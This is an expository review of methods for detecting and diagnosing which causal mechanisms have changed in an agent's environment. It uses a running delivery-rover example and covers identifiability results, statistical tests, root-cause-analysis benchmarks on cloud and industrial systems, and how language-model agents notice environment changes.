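*Tackling Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning via Causal-Origin Representation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a third method, COREP, in which the agent acts without identifying what has changed. COREP uses two neural networks that represent relations between state variables as graphs. One network updates continuously, while the other updates only when the agent's recent errors in predicting its future reward move outside their usual range. The second network should therefore keep what is stable across environments. The policy uses both networks.

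COREP outperformed the model behind FANS-RL on a range of simulated robot tasks and did nearly as well as an agent with full information about the changes. But the test suited a method that doesn't diagnose changes, because the researchers multiplied the whole predicted next state by a randomly varying factor at every step. All the state variables therefore changed together, leaving no small set of changed variables to find. The results show that an agent can cope with some changes without identifying them, but they don't help an operator who has to decide what to repair.

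All three methods were evaluated mainly by the reward they earned. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* tested identification of the change more directly in its 2026 experiment with reversed motors, though this was an easy case.

### What the robust-agent theorems prove

By the theorem of Richens and Everitt mentioned earlier, an agent that does well after many different shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. The model is exact if the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible reward, is zero. The theorem does not show that the agent can identify the shifts.

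An agent's choices can reveal its causal model. Suppose the rover's only decision is whether to warn a customer that a delivery will be late, and it scores a point for each correct prediction. An examiner announces a shift in which a fraction q of deliveries will involve a forced slip and all the others will be forced to arrive on time. If a slip makes a delivery late with probability 0.8, the overall probability of lateness is 0.8q. The best policy is to warn when this exceeds 0.5, which happens when q passes 0.625. An examiner who sees only where the rover switches can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover P(late | slip) = 0.8. A slightly suboptimal rover may switch at a slightly different point, which gives an approximate answer.

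The example works because the examiner tells the rover what q is. The theorem likewise assumes a good policy for each shift. Richens and Everitt note that the reverse was already known: someone with a causal model can find a good policy for a given shift. Neither result explains how to identify the shift from new data.

Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in a 2025 paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Mediation means that the agent's decision affects the environment, which in turn affects its reward, as when a rover steers. This makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, but it still assumes that the agent is robust and concludes that it has learned a causal model. It doesn't follow that an agent with a causal model can identify a shift.

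When different shifts call for different actions, an agent that does well without being told the shift must have identified it at least well enough to choose between those actions. But even a perfect causal model doesn't guarantee that the agent can do this. Suppose the rover knows exactly what rain and worn tyres would each do, but records only slips and arrival times. Environments A and B then give it identical data, so it can't tell whether it needs new tyres unless it can run a test that distinguishes them, such as driving on a road it knows to be dry.

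## What cannot be identified, and how much data is needed

A diagnosis can fail in two ways. Sometimes several sets of changed mechanisms fit the recorded variables equally well, and no number of deliveries will distinguish them. The agent then needs a new sensor, a probe or a further assumption. In other cases the data would eventually distinguish the sets, but the agent doesn't have enough of it. More data or a better test can solve this problem.

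### When a variable is not measured

Suppose the rover has no moisture sensor and can't choose its roads. Its slip rate has risen from 0.18 to 0.38, so the operator knows that

P(W) × P(S | wet) + (1 − P(W)) × P(S | dry) = 0.38

This is one equation with three unknowns. Environments A and B both solve it, and so does a mixture of the two, with 45% wet ground and slip rates of 0.6 and 0.2. An operator who assumes sparse changes can rule out the mixture, but still can't choose between A and B. Any given delivery record is as likely in A as in B, so an operator who starts out thinking rain is twice as likely as worn tyres will still think it is twice as likely after a million deliveries.

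P(D | S) hasn't changed, so if the graph is right, the road is open and the problem is the weather, the tyres or both.

With even a poor moisture sensor, the operator can distinguish A from B given enough deliveries. The table shows how many it typically takes to reach odds of 20 to 1 for A over B when A is true.

| Moisture sensor | Evidence per delivery, in nats | Deliveries needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
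| None | 0 | No number is enough |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.020 | about 150 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.196 | about 15 |
| Always right | 0.679 | about 4 |

These figures assume that the operator knows the sensor's error rate and that this rate is the same in both environments. If the sensor might also have changed, the operator again has one more unknown than equations.

### Detecting hidden common causes

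Wet ground directly affects only slips, so leaving it out makes the diagnosis vague but not wrong. An unmeasured variable that affects two measured ones can make the diagnosis wrong, as when heavy loads led the operator to blame the road for worn tyres. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) uses changes between environments to find such variables.

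Their first measure compares what usually accompanies an event with what happens when someone forces the event. In the rover's training environment, 80% of deliveries with a slip are late, and 80% would also be late if a technician caused slips at random. The figures differ in the other direction, since 64% of late deliveries involve a slip, but 18% would if someone made the rover late by holding it at the customer's door. When one variable causes the other and they have no hidden common cause, only one of the two comparisons shows a discrepancy. If heavy loads cause both slips and delays, both comparisons show one, because a slip is evidence of a heavy load only when it happens naturally. The measure is based on the smaller discrepancy, so it is zero unless both exist.

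The second measure relies on sparse changes instead of forced events. If the mechanisms for slips and lateness change independently, each in a fifth of cities, both should change in only 4% of cities. If they seem to change together much more often, a hidden cause has probably changed. Reddy and Balasubramanian take the environments in which both changed and check whether the two variables' averages rise and fall together. They assume that any change in the hidden cause shows up in every variable it affects. The measure is less convincing for slips and lateness, because slips cause lateness and the two averages would tend to move together anyway.

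The tests used only simulated yes/no data, with 10 to 25 variables and as many environments as variables. Of the pairs the method flagged, 64% to 83% had a hidden common cause, and it found 72% to 100% of all such pairs. Raising the sample from 100 to 500 records per environment barely improved the precision, so the false positives probably didn't come from a shortage of data. The method needs many environments, so it offers little help to a rover that has seen one training city and one new one.

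### Faithfulness

Many methods for unknown graphs assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel. In the earlier failure, with more rain and new tyres, the changes between two environments cancelled, but influences along different paths can also cancel within a single environment.

Suppose that wet weather also empties the pavements, which helps the rover to arrive on time. On wet ground it is now late after 30% of slips and 4% of other deliveries, while the figures for dry ground are still 80% and 10%. The overall rate of lateness is then the same on both:

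Wet: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.17

Dry: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Wet ground (W) affects lateness (D) in two ways that cancel out, so the two variables are independent. They become dependent once we know whether the wheels slipped (S). For an algorithm that assumes faithfulness and no hidden causes, the only graph that fits this pattern is W → S ← D, in which being late makes the wheels slip.

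The mistake does no harm until something changes. If the tyres wear down as in environment B, lateness rises to 22% on wet ground and 31% on dry ground. An operator using the wrong graph would find that both P(D) and P(S | W, D) had changed, and would look for a second fault that doesn't exist.

With limited data, a near-cancellation can cause the same mistake. If 19% of wet deliveries were late instead of 17%, the operator would need almost 19,000 deliveries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

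### When the agent sees only pixels

A rover's camera produces millions of pixel values, none of which is a variable like "wet ground" or "slip". Asking which mechanism has changed is meaningless until a person or an algorithm has chosen the variables. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables and their graph from the raw observations. It usually assumes that hidden causal variables produce each observation through an unknown function that is the same in every environment.

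Data from one environment can't determine the variables. In the linear version of the rover, slippage equals water depth plus noise. We could describe the same images using water depth and slippage, with an arrow between them, or using water depth and the noise (call it "grip"), with no arrow. If a worn tyre adds a constant to slippage, one mechanism changes under either description, so this soft intervention doesn't help us choose. Locking the wheels so that they never slip does, because slippage then no longer depends on water depth, as it should after a hard intervention, whereas "grip" would be completely determined by water depth. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes hard interventions for this reason.

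They prove that the variables and graph are then identifiable up to relabelling and rescaling, even if nobody knows which variable was altered in each environment. With two variables, data from an unaltered environment and from one intervention on each variable are enough, provided that the old and new mechanisms aren't fine-tuned to each other. With more variables, their theorem requires two different interventions on each one, so the rover's three variables would require six environments. The researcher must know how many variables there are and which pairs of environments share a target.

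No amount of such data can remove the remaining ambiguity, because any relabelled and rescaled version of the variables can produce the same images with an equally sparse set of changes. The agent can still do much of the diagnosis. It can learn that the mechanism of "variable 2" has changed and those of variables 1 and 3 have not, but a person has to look at the images to see that variable 2 is slippage. Relabelling and rescaling also don't change the strength of each causal influence, if we measure it by KL divergence. The experiments used only two or three hidden variables, and in the main one each "image" was just two numbers.

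Later results relax these conditions but usually give a less precise answer. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) shows how to recover the hidden graph from at most one unknown intervention per variable, without assuming faithfulness or knowing the number of variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows soft interventions on several unknown variables at once. Its method recovers the whole graph if the noise is additive and Gaussian and the environments differ enough, but a recovered variable may be mixed with some of its parents. In the chain W → S → D, this would affect only lateness, since the recovered "lateness" could be a blend of lateness and slippage. The diagnosis would still be correct, because the blend's distribution given slippage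 changes exactly when the distribution of lateness given slippage does. However, the paper's conditions would require more than a dozen environments for these three variables.

Linear systems need fewer environments. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) recover the variables, the graph and which mechanisms changed in each environment, up to relabelling and rescaling, from a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. For each pair of variables, one environment must alter the first but not the second, and another must alter the second but not the first. Six altered environments and the baseline are therefore enough for twenty variables. This result requires hard interventions. With soft interventions on several unknown variables, each variable in a linear system can be recovered only up to a mixture with its direct and indirect causes,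 according to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025).

| Source | Changes allowed | From variables to observations | What the data determine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Hard, one variable at a time | Any smooth, invertible function | Graph and variables |
| Ng and colleagues | Soft or hard, several at once | Any smooth, invertible function | Graph, and variables mixed with some parents |
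| Lee, Jin and Aragam | Hard, several at once | Linear | Graph, variables and changed sets |

If the conditions for identifying each variable separately don't hold, an agent may still be able to recover groups of variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines this weaker goal, in which each learned block matches a block of true variables. A rover that had learned "ground and wheels" as one block could report a change there, but couldn't tell whether rain or worn tyres had caused it.

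Most of these results assume unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam give guarantees for finite samples, but they write that even basic statistical properties of such methods are poorly understood. The assumption that the camera stays the same can also fail for a deployed agent, for example when the lens is dirty or mirrored.

### Why conditional tests need assumptions

Even when every variable is measured and the graph is known, a test of a mechanism with continuous parents needs further assumptions. Lee and colleagues prove this in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. They show that if a test gives a false alarm with probability at most 5% for every pair of environments with the same mechanism, it also detects any real change with probability at most 5%, however large the change and however many records the operator has.

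The reason is that a strange but unchanged mechanism can imitate any change. Suppose the rover records water depth to unlimited precision and its tyres really have worn down. A short proof by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, goes as follows when we apply it to the rover:

1. Collect a huge number M of real delivery records from the old and new cities. No two of them have exactly the same water depth.
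2. Imagine a world in which every delivery is a copy of one of these records, picked at random. In that world, the exact depth determines both the city and whether the wheels slip. Once we know the depth, the city gives no further information about slips, so by definition the mechanism for slips is the same in both cities.
3. A valid test must therefore raise an alarm in that world at most 5% of the time.
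4. A sample of n copies looks just like a sample of n real deliveries unless it contains the same record twice. The probability of that is at most n(n − 1)/2M.
5. The test's power in the real world is therefore at most 5% plus n(n − 1)/2M. We can make M as large as we like, so the power is at most 5%.

With 1,000 deliveries and a billion stored records, the extra term is only 0.05%.

The result goes back to *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018), which proved it for tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. The proof hides one variable in the later decimal places of another. For the rover, we could write the city into the sixth decimal place of the water depth, so that 3.27 mm becomes 3.270001 mm in the new city. The records hardly change, but the city can now be read from the depth, so the slips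 in both cities can be explained by a single bizarre rule in which grip depends on the sixth decimal place.

The original theorem doesn't directly cover the case where an operator fixes the number of records from each city. Lee and colleagues extend it to this case by drawing a larger random sample, which almost always contains enough records from both cities, and running the two-sample test on part of it. If the two-sample test had useful power, the resulting independence test would too, and Shah and Peters had already ruled that out.

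An ordinary two-sample test doesn't have this problem. Shuffling the labels controls false alarms whatever the shape of the distributions, and the test can still detect changes. The same is true for a variable without parents, such as the weather. In this sense, detecting that something has changed is provably easier than showing that a particular mechanism with continuous causes has changed.

### Assumptions that restore power

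The theorem doesn't apply to the rover's original wet-or-dry records, because the same parent values keep recurring. This repetition lets the operator shuffle the labels among the wet deliveries and, separately, among the dry ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this controls false alarms at any sample size. But ten yes/no parents have 1,024 possible combinations, and if none occurs twice, there is nothing to shuffle and the test never raises an alarm.

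For continuous parents, one solution is to assume that similar parent values give similar outcomes, and to shuffle within narrow bins. If L limits how fast the distribution of outcomes can change with the parent, and h is the width of the bins, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α + L × h × √(2n)

The guarantee can require very narrow bins. Suppose the operator has 1,000 deliveries and wants a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to have an actual rate of at most 6%. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, the bins can be at most about 0.002 mm wide. For depths spread evenly over 10 mm, that makes about 4,500 bins, and four deliveries in five would be alone in their bins. Wider bins may work well in practice, but this bound would not guarantee the 6% limit for them.

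Other tests make different assumptions. Yan and Zhang's distance-based test requires twice-differentiable densities. Shah and Peters' Generalised Covariance Measure requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, so neither regression has to be very accurate by itself. Shah and Peters also note that conditional independence is testable if one of the conditional distributions is already known. An agent with an exact world model could use this by simulating slips at the depths it encounters and comparing them with the real ones.

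Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for tyres, because a difference of a millionth of a millimetre in water depth surely doesn't affect their grip. The assumption is riskier for software, which may switch modes at an exact threshold or treat customers differently according to their identification numbers.

### How many interventions and samples

*Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much data suffices when all the variables are discrete and the graph is known. In one example, an engineer has designed a circuit in a simulator and wants to check whether the real circuit behaves the same way. The engineer can hold some voltages fixed and measure the rest.

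Their test distinguishes the case where the two systems are identical from the case where some intervention makes their distributions differ by more than ε in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If each variable has few parents and hidden common causes link only small groups of variables, the test needs on the order of log n interventions for a system of n variables and, ignoring logarithmic factors, n/ε² samples per intervention. Its answer is correct with probability at least two thirds, and taking the majority answer from repeated runs raises that probability.

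Going from 100 variables to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of interventions, but each intervention needs about 100 times as many samples. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples per intervention. Learning the whole model takes on the order of n²/ε⁴ samples per intervention. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for 20 variables and ε = 0.1, learning the model takes 4 million samples per intervention, while the test takes 2,000.

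Acharya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of interventions needed to compare two unknown systems. It holds even for an experimenter who chooses each intervention after seeing the results of the last. For yes/no variables, the worst case needs on the order of

2^(ℓd − 2) × log n

interventions, where d is the largest number of parents and ℓ is the size of the largest group of variables linked by hidden common causes. With three parents, the first factor is 2 if there are no hidden causes, 16 if they link variables in pairs and 1,024 if they link groups of four. As with the sample bound for CITE in linear systems, the number of connections can matter much more than the number of variables.

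The test shows only whether the two systems differ, so an operator would still have to find the changed mechanism.

### No detected change is not evidence of stability

Suppose the rover makes 80 deliveries on dry ground in a new city and slips on 8 of them, which matches the training rate of 10%. No test would report a change, but a 95% confidence interval for the new slip rate runs from about 5% to over 18%, so the tyres could be considerably worse than before.

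Several of the methods described earlier nevertheless treat a mechanism as unchanged when a test detects no change. Invariant causal prediction keeps every subset of predictors for which the test does not reject invariance, and Budhathoki and colleagues suggest assigning a contribution of zero to any mechanism with no detected change. With little data, these methods will tend to miss some of the mechanisms that have changed. An agent that keeps every mechanism not identified as changed will then rely on some that no longer hold.

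Positive evidence of stability requires an equivalence test. The operator first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be harmless. For the rover, a rise of 5 percentage points in the slip rate adds 3.5 points to the rate of lateness, which the operator might accept. Unlike a standard test, which assumes no change, the equivalence test assumes that the slip rate has moved by at least the margin. The operator declares the mechanism stable only if the data rule that out. A simple version computes a 90% confidence interval for the change and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. The chance of wrongly declaring stability is then at most about 5%.

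Confirming stability takes much more data than detecting a large change. If the tyres are unchanged and the training rates are known exactly, the operator needs about 310 deliveries on dry ground for an 80% chance of confirming stability. Wet ground needs about 860, because a slip rate near 50% is harder to estimate. Only a fifth of deliveries are on wet ground, so the operator would need about 4,300 deliveries in all, or about 1,200 if the rover can choose its roads. Detecting the worn tyres of environment B takes about 22 deliveries. Ruling out that exact environment in favour of "no change" takes about 27, but this doesn't rule out any milder wear.

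The test of Acharya and colleagues is unlikely to accept two systems that differ by more than ε, which is part of what an equivalence test needs. But it guarantees acceptance only when the systems are identical, so it may reject two systems whose differences are too small to matter.

When a mechanism's parents are continuous, we again have to assume that the mechanism is smooth. If the tyres lose their grip only in water between 7.1 and 7.2 mm deep, and the rover has never driven through water of that depth, the operator can't rule out the fault from the rover's records without assuming that grip at 7.15 mm is close to grip at 7 mm.

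## Accuracy on real systems, and whether real changes are sparse

Researchers can measure how often a diagnosis is right only in systems where they know which mechanism changed. Most of the evidence comes from cloud applications where they deliberately broke one component. Methods that ignore causal structure have done surprisingly well in these tests, partly because many of the faults were easy to see.

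### Faults injected into cloud software

PetShop is the cloud application on which PRIM, the network trained on simulated faults, had mixed results. Hardt, Orchard and colleagues (2023), in *The PetShop Dataset*, injected 68 faults into it, such as memory leaks, overloaded processors and wrong settings. Each fault had exactly one root cause and made the customer-facing website slower or less reliable. A method had to name the faulty component from measurements taken every five minutes. Pooling the results over all 68 faults gives:

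| Method | Uses the graph? | True cause ranked first | In the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked correlation | No | 65% | 78% |
| Traversal | Yes | 54% | 87% |
| CIRCA | Yes | 38% | 79% |
| Counterfactual attribution | Yes | 24% | 49% |
| RCD | Learns part of it | 21% | 37% |
| ε-Diagnosis | No | 1% | 9% |

Ranked correlation orders the components that look abnormal by how strongly they correlate with the website's problem. Traversal looks for an abnormal component that has no abnormal parents and is connected to the website by a chain of abnormal components. CIRCA predicts each variable from its parents by linear regression and checks whether the predictions are still accurate. RCD treats the environment as a variable, as CD-NOD does, and searches for the variables it affects.

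The graph helped to get the true cause into the top three, but plain correlation was best at ranking it first. Hardt and colleagues suggest two reasons. There was too little data to estimate a causal model well, and the website is at the end of the causal chain and shares no common cause with other components. Using correlation therefore couldn't lead to mistaking an effect of the problem for its cause, as it might elsewhere. They also ran the methods on data from normal operation, and every method still reported root causes.

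*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark, with 735 faults in three applications: Online Boutique (12 services), Sock Shop (15) and Train Ticket (64). In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) reran published methods and some simple rules on two of the RCAEval datasets, RE1 (125 faults per application) and RE2 (90 per application). The table shows how often some of them ranked the faulty service first.

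| Method | Online Boutique, RE1 / RE2 | Sock Shop, RE1 / RE2 | Train Ticket, RE1 / RE2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRCA (causal) | 67% / 67% | 70% / 78% | 33% / 54% |
| CausalRCA (causal) | 62% / 21% | 18% / 15% | 14% / 21% |
| BARO (ranks deviations) | 74% / 14% | 85% / 7% | 56% / 67% |
| Largest z-score | 50% / 78% | 74% / 84% | 42% / 41% |
| Threshold rule | 73% / 73% | 93% / 94% | 28% / 79% |

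The best method on each of the six datasets ignores causal structure, though it isn't always the same method. BARO's accuracy fell sharply on two applications because of the disk metrics. RE2 records disk activity for every service and RE1 does not, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 158 of 180 cases, whatever the fault was. The true cause was still in BARO's top three about nine times out of ten.

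Hu and colleagues also found that technical details could reverse a comparison. RCAEval's software reads a different input file from the one its documentation describes. CIRCA clearly beat RCD on two applications with the documented file and clearly lost on both with the file the software reads. After an update to a software library, CausalRCA returned the input columns in their original order, with no error message. I would therefore treat differences of a few percentage points on these benchmarks as uninformative.

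### Why simple rules do well

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined where symptoms appeared in 737 faults from several public datasets. In 68% of cases, only the faulty service had pronounced symptoms, so a rule that picks the most abnormal service would succeed. In 18%, no service had pronounced symptoms. Only 14% had stronger symptoms outside the faulty service than in it, and causal reasoning should help most in these cases.

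They then built a harder benchmark on Train Ticket, with a more varied workload and 25 types of fault. They injected 9,152 faults and kept the 1,430 that visibly affected users. Eleven published methods, including CausalRCA and BARO, ranked the true cause first 21% of the time on average, and the best did so 37% of the time. These faults are probably more relevant to operators than those in the older datasets, but the selection leaves out faults that do damage without visibly affecting users.

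Scores are also low on OpenRCA, another benchmark of cloud failures. It doesn't give methods the time of the fault or a clean period of normal data, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). Hu and colleagues adapted six methods to it, and none scored above 24% on any of its four parts, even with partial credit.

### Deep causal models

The neural-network method of Rahman and colleagues provides the strongest recent evidence for causal methods on this kind of data. On Sock Shop, it ranked the true cause first for 88% of faults, compared with 75% for ranking by z-score and 65% for CIRCA. On Online Boutique, it scored 78% and z-score ranking scored 70%, but the difference was not statistically significant. CIRCA had the true call graph, while the neural-network method assumed only that any service might affect the symptom and that a hidden common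 cause might affect them all.

These faults match those in RE1 in type and number, and there Hu and colleagues' threshold rule scored 93% on Sock Shop and 73% on Online Boutique. The comparison is rough because BARO's scores differ between the two studies. Still, it's not clear that the neural networks beat a good simple rule. They are also slow, taking 41 seconds to test one variable, compared with 0.4 seconds for RCD.

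The advantage is clearer when a large upstream change makes variables with unchanged mechanisms move more than some variables whose mechanisms did change. Rahman and colleagues simulated such cases with ten variables, five of which had changed mechanisms. Their method ranked all five at the top in 54% of trials, while BARO and the z-score ranking did so in only 14%.

The method needs a lot of data after the change. In another simulation, with eight measured variables, four hidden causes and three changed mechanisms, the three methods put exactly the right variables at the top this often:

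| Normal samples | Anomalous samples | Neural networks | BARO | RCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| 500 | 500 | 47% | 47% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27% | 35% | 24% |
| 100 | 100 | 23% | 24% | 2% |

With only 100 anomalous samples, ranking deviations is at least as good, and none of the methods is reliable.

### Water and building systems

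A rover is more like an industrial plant than a website, since it has sensors, motors and control loops. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis on three such systems and found much lower accuracy than on cloud software. The table shows how often the best method of each kind ranked the true cause first.

| System | Faults | Best statistical method | Best method with a learned graph |
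| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water distribution | 14 | 21% | 21% |
| Water treatment | 36 | 19% | 11% |
| Building climate control | 48 | 15% | 10% |

The main problem is that the faulty component often looks normal. Suppose a thermostat's sensor starts reading two degrees too low. The controller heats the room until the sensor shows the usual 21 degrees, so the faulty reading returns to normal while the heating power rises. Muhammad and colleagues ranked the sensors by how far their readings had risen, and the true cause was missing from the top 15 in 53 of the 98 faults. In 43 of those 53, its reading hadn't risen at all.

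A causal method should in principle handle this, because the relation between the room and the sensor has changed even if the reading has not. But it needs the right graph, and the learned graphs were poor. Learning them from several days of normal data didn't help. In the water-treatment system, the true cause was in the learned graph 86% of the time, but the methods ranked it first at most 8% of the time. The study didn't test a graph drawn by engineers, which might give better results.

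Muhammad and colleagues also gave a language model a summary of the evidence on up to 15 preselected candidate causes. The model ranked the true cause first in 33% of the water-distribution faults, 21% of the water-treatment faults and 15% of the building faults. With so few faults, these are at best small improvements.

### Devices with known causal structure

The causal chambers are a cleaner test, because their builders know the physics and can change one variable at a time. Rahman and colleagues used the light tunnel, which has 38 variables and 57 causal arrows. They compared 10,000 normal measurements with 1,000 from each of 52 experiments that each altered one variable. When every variable was visible, the best causal method, RCG, identified the altered variable in all 52 cases. RCD's accuracy was 90% and the neural networks' was 88%.

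They then hid the altered variable and counted a diagnosis as correct only if it named all the variables that the hidden one directly affects. RCG fell to 50% and RCD to 69%. The neural networks scored 87% according to the paper's text but 85% according to its abstract, and the best competing method scored 73%. When there were several variables to find, the neural networks found them all 63% of the time. RCD never did, because it keeps only one candidate.

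These results show that causal methods can be very accurate on a real device with good data and a correct graph, but the results don't extend to an agent that has to learn its variables from images. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested methods for learning such variables on an optical experiment with known causal factors. None of these methods recovered the factors, and most also failed on a simpler simulated version.

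### Reasons to expect few changes

These benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often real changes are sparse, because the researchers usually injected one fault at a time. The main argument for sparsity is that mechanisms are independent, so a fault in one doesn't cause a fault in another. Suppose a system has 20 mechanisms and each has a 1% chance of changing in any month, independently of the rest. If at least one has changed in the past month, there is a 91% chance that only one has, but over a year that chance falls to 25%. An operator can therefore make sparsity more plausible by comparing new data with recent data instead of the original training data.

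This calculation assumes that the changes happen independently, which is a stronger assumption than that the mechanisms are independent. Changing the weather doesn't alter the tyres, but moving the rover to another city may change the weather, the roads and the loads at once. Sparse changes are therefore more plausible for a fault in a running system than for a move to a new setting. Hardt and colleagues think that two services are unlikely to fail independently at the same moment, but that an unmeasured common cause could make several fail together.

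There is some evidence of sparsity in data that nobody tampered with. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, study changes in P(Y | X) and assume that only a few of the features in X account for them. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model and adds a correction:

new prediction = old prediction + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

A penalty on the size of the δs sets most of them to zero, and the features whose δs remain nonzero explain the change. If only a of the k features have changed, the squared error in the δs is on the order of a × log k / n for n new records, so the method needs far fewer records when the change is sparse. On medical records, the method found that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared, which agrees with the medical literature.

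This is encouraging, but it's evidence for a different kind of sparsity, in which few features matter within one relation. The penalty also favours short explanations, so finding one is only weak evidence that the true change was simple.

### Evidence for dense changes

Lyu and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that changes in P(Y | X) were the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real datasets. This is a problem for methods that assume P(Y | X) stays the same, but it doesn't show that many mechanisms changed. In the rover's environment B, for example, only P(slip | ground) changes. A change in P(Y | X) can also come from a single unmeasured cause of Y.

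A more direct challenge comes from Jeong and Rothenhäusler's *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Under Random, Dense Distributional Shifts* (2024). In their model, a new environment differs from the old one through a great many small, random changes, which together slightly reweight every kind of event. The average of any quantity then moves by approximately

δ × (standard deviation of the quantity) × (a random draw from the standard normal distribution)

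where δ measures the overall strength of the shift. For a probability that depends on a condition, such as P(slip | wet), we also divide by the square root of how common the condition is.

For the rover with δ = 0.05, P(W) typically changes by 0.02, P(slip | wet) by 0.06 and P(slip | dry) by 0.02. P(late | slip) changes by about 0.05 and P(late | no slip) by about 0.02. The three mechanisms and the factors of the reversed graph have all changed, so counting changes no longer shows which way the arrows point.

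Whether an operator notices depends on the amount of data. With 400 new deliveries, the random shift is only as large as the sampling error. With 10,000, separate tests would flag the weather about 64% of the time, and the tyres and the road about 85% of the time each. The diagnosis would look sparse at first and become dense as more data came in.

Real shifts may well combine a few large changes with many tiny ones. The data Kulinski and colleagues used to test their sensor method are consistent with this, since natural drift triggered the standard alarm even without an attack.

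### How sparsity depends on the variables

The same event can look like a sparse or a dense change, depending on which variables the operator records. In the light tunnel, hiding one altered variable made a single change look like as many as seven, because each variable that the hidden one directly affected seemed to follow a new mechanism.

The rover has the same problem if it records slips separately for each of its four wheels. When all the tyres wear down, four mechanisms change. If it also records tread depth, only the mechanism for tread depth changes, because the chance of a slip given the ground and the tread stays the same. Adding a variable can make a change sparser. Merging variables can too, but it loses detail. A rover that records only lateness has one mechanism, so every change is confined to it.

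The features that a method like SGShift uses to explain a change also depend on the measurement scale. Worn tyres raise the slip rate by 20 percentage points on both wet and dry ground, so on the probability scale the correction is a constant and involves no features. On the log-odds scale, which is standard for yes/no outcomes, the correction is 0.85 on wet ground and 1.35 on dry ground, so the explanation includes the state of the ground.

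### What happens when many mechanisms have changed

Suppose everything gets a little worse for the rover, and lateness rises from 22.6% to 35%. For each change, the table shows how many new deliveries an operator who knows the graph and the training rates would need for an 80% chance of detecting it. The table also shows how much each change adds to lateness if we replace the mechanisms in causal order.

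| Mechanism | Change | Deliveries needed | Added lateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet ground | 0.2 → 0.3 | about 190 | 2.8 points |
| Slips | Wet 0.5 → 0.6, dry 0.1 → 0.15 | about 430 | 4.6 points |
| Lateness | Slip 0.8 → 0.85, no slip 0.1 → 0.15 | about 560 | 5.0 points |

Testing each mechanism separately doesn't require the changes to be sparse, so the operator would find all three changes given enough data, but would miss some with less.

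A method that allows only one change would select the weather, however much data it had, because that change improves the fit the most. The weather has changed, but that would explain less than a quarter of the extra lateness. Methods that also have to learn the graph can fail completely, as the Mechanism Shift Score does when every mechanism changes between every pair of environments.

Rahman and colleagues' method is more conservative. It tests each variable by letting all the other mechanisms change, so it doesn't assume that changes are sparse. With unlimited data and the right graph, every variable it flags has changed, but it may miss others that have changed if there are hidden common causes.

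An operator could also set a margin for each mechanism and look only for changes that exceed it, as in an equivalence test. This would avoid flagging every trivial difference when the dataset is large. But the margins should be based on how much each change affects lateness, because the weather change is the easiest of the three to detect and does the least harm.

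## How well language-model agents notice and diagnose changes

Language-model agents rarely run a statistical test on each mechanism. They act, read the results as text, and must work out whether their understanding of the environment is still correct. An agent driving the rover in a city where the tyres had worn down could go wrong in four ways. It might never take the dry roads that would reveal the problem, overlook the extra slips, attribute them to the rain, or correctly identify the tyres as the cause but keep driving as before.

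Several recent benchmarks change an agent's environment without telling it and show which of these failures are common. They mostly leave out the strongest models of late 2026, so their absolute scores are probably out of date.

### Seeking evidence

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline, comparing 517 people with five language models on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. Each participant first explored a world freely. In one kind of task, the participant then entered a version of that world where a rule changed at some point, and had to identify the step at which it changed.

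People beat all five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B) on this and the two other kinds of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had a single attempt.

People and models also explored differently. Resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat the moves they had just made, which is a good way to check a hypothesis, but the models did this much less.

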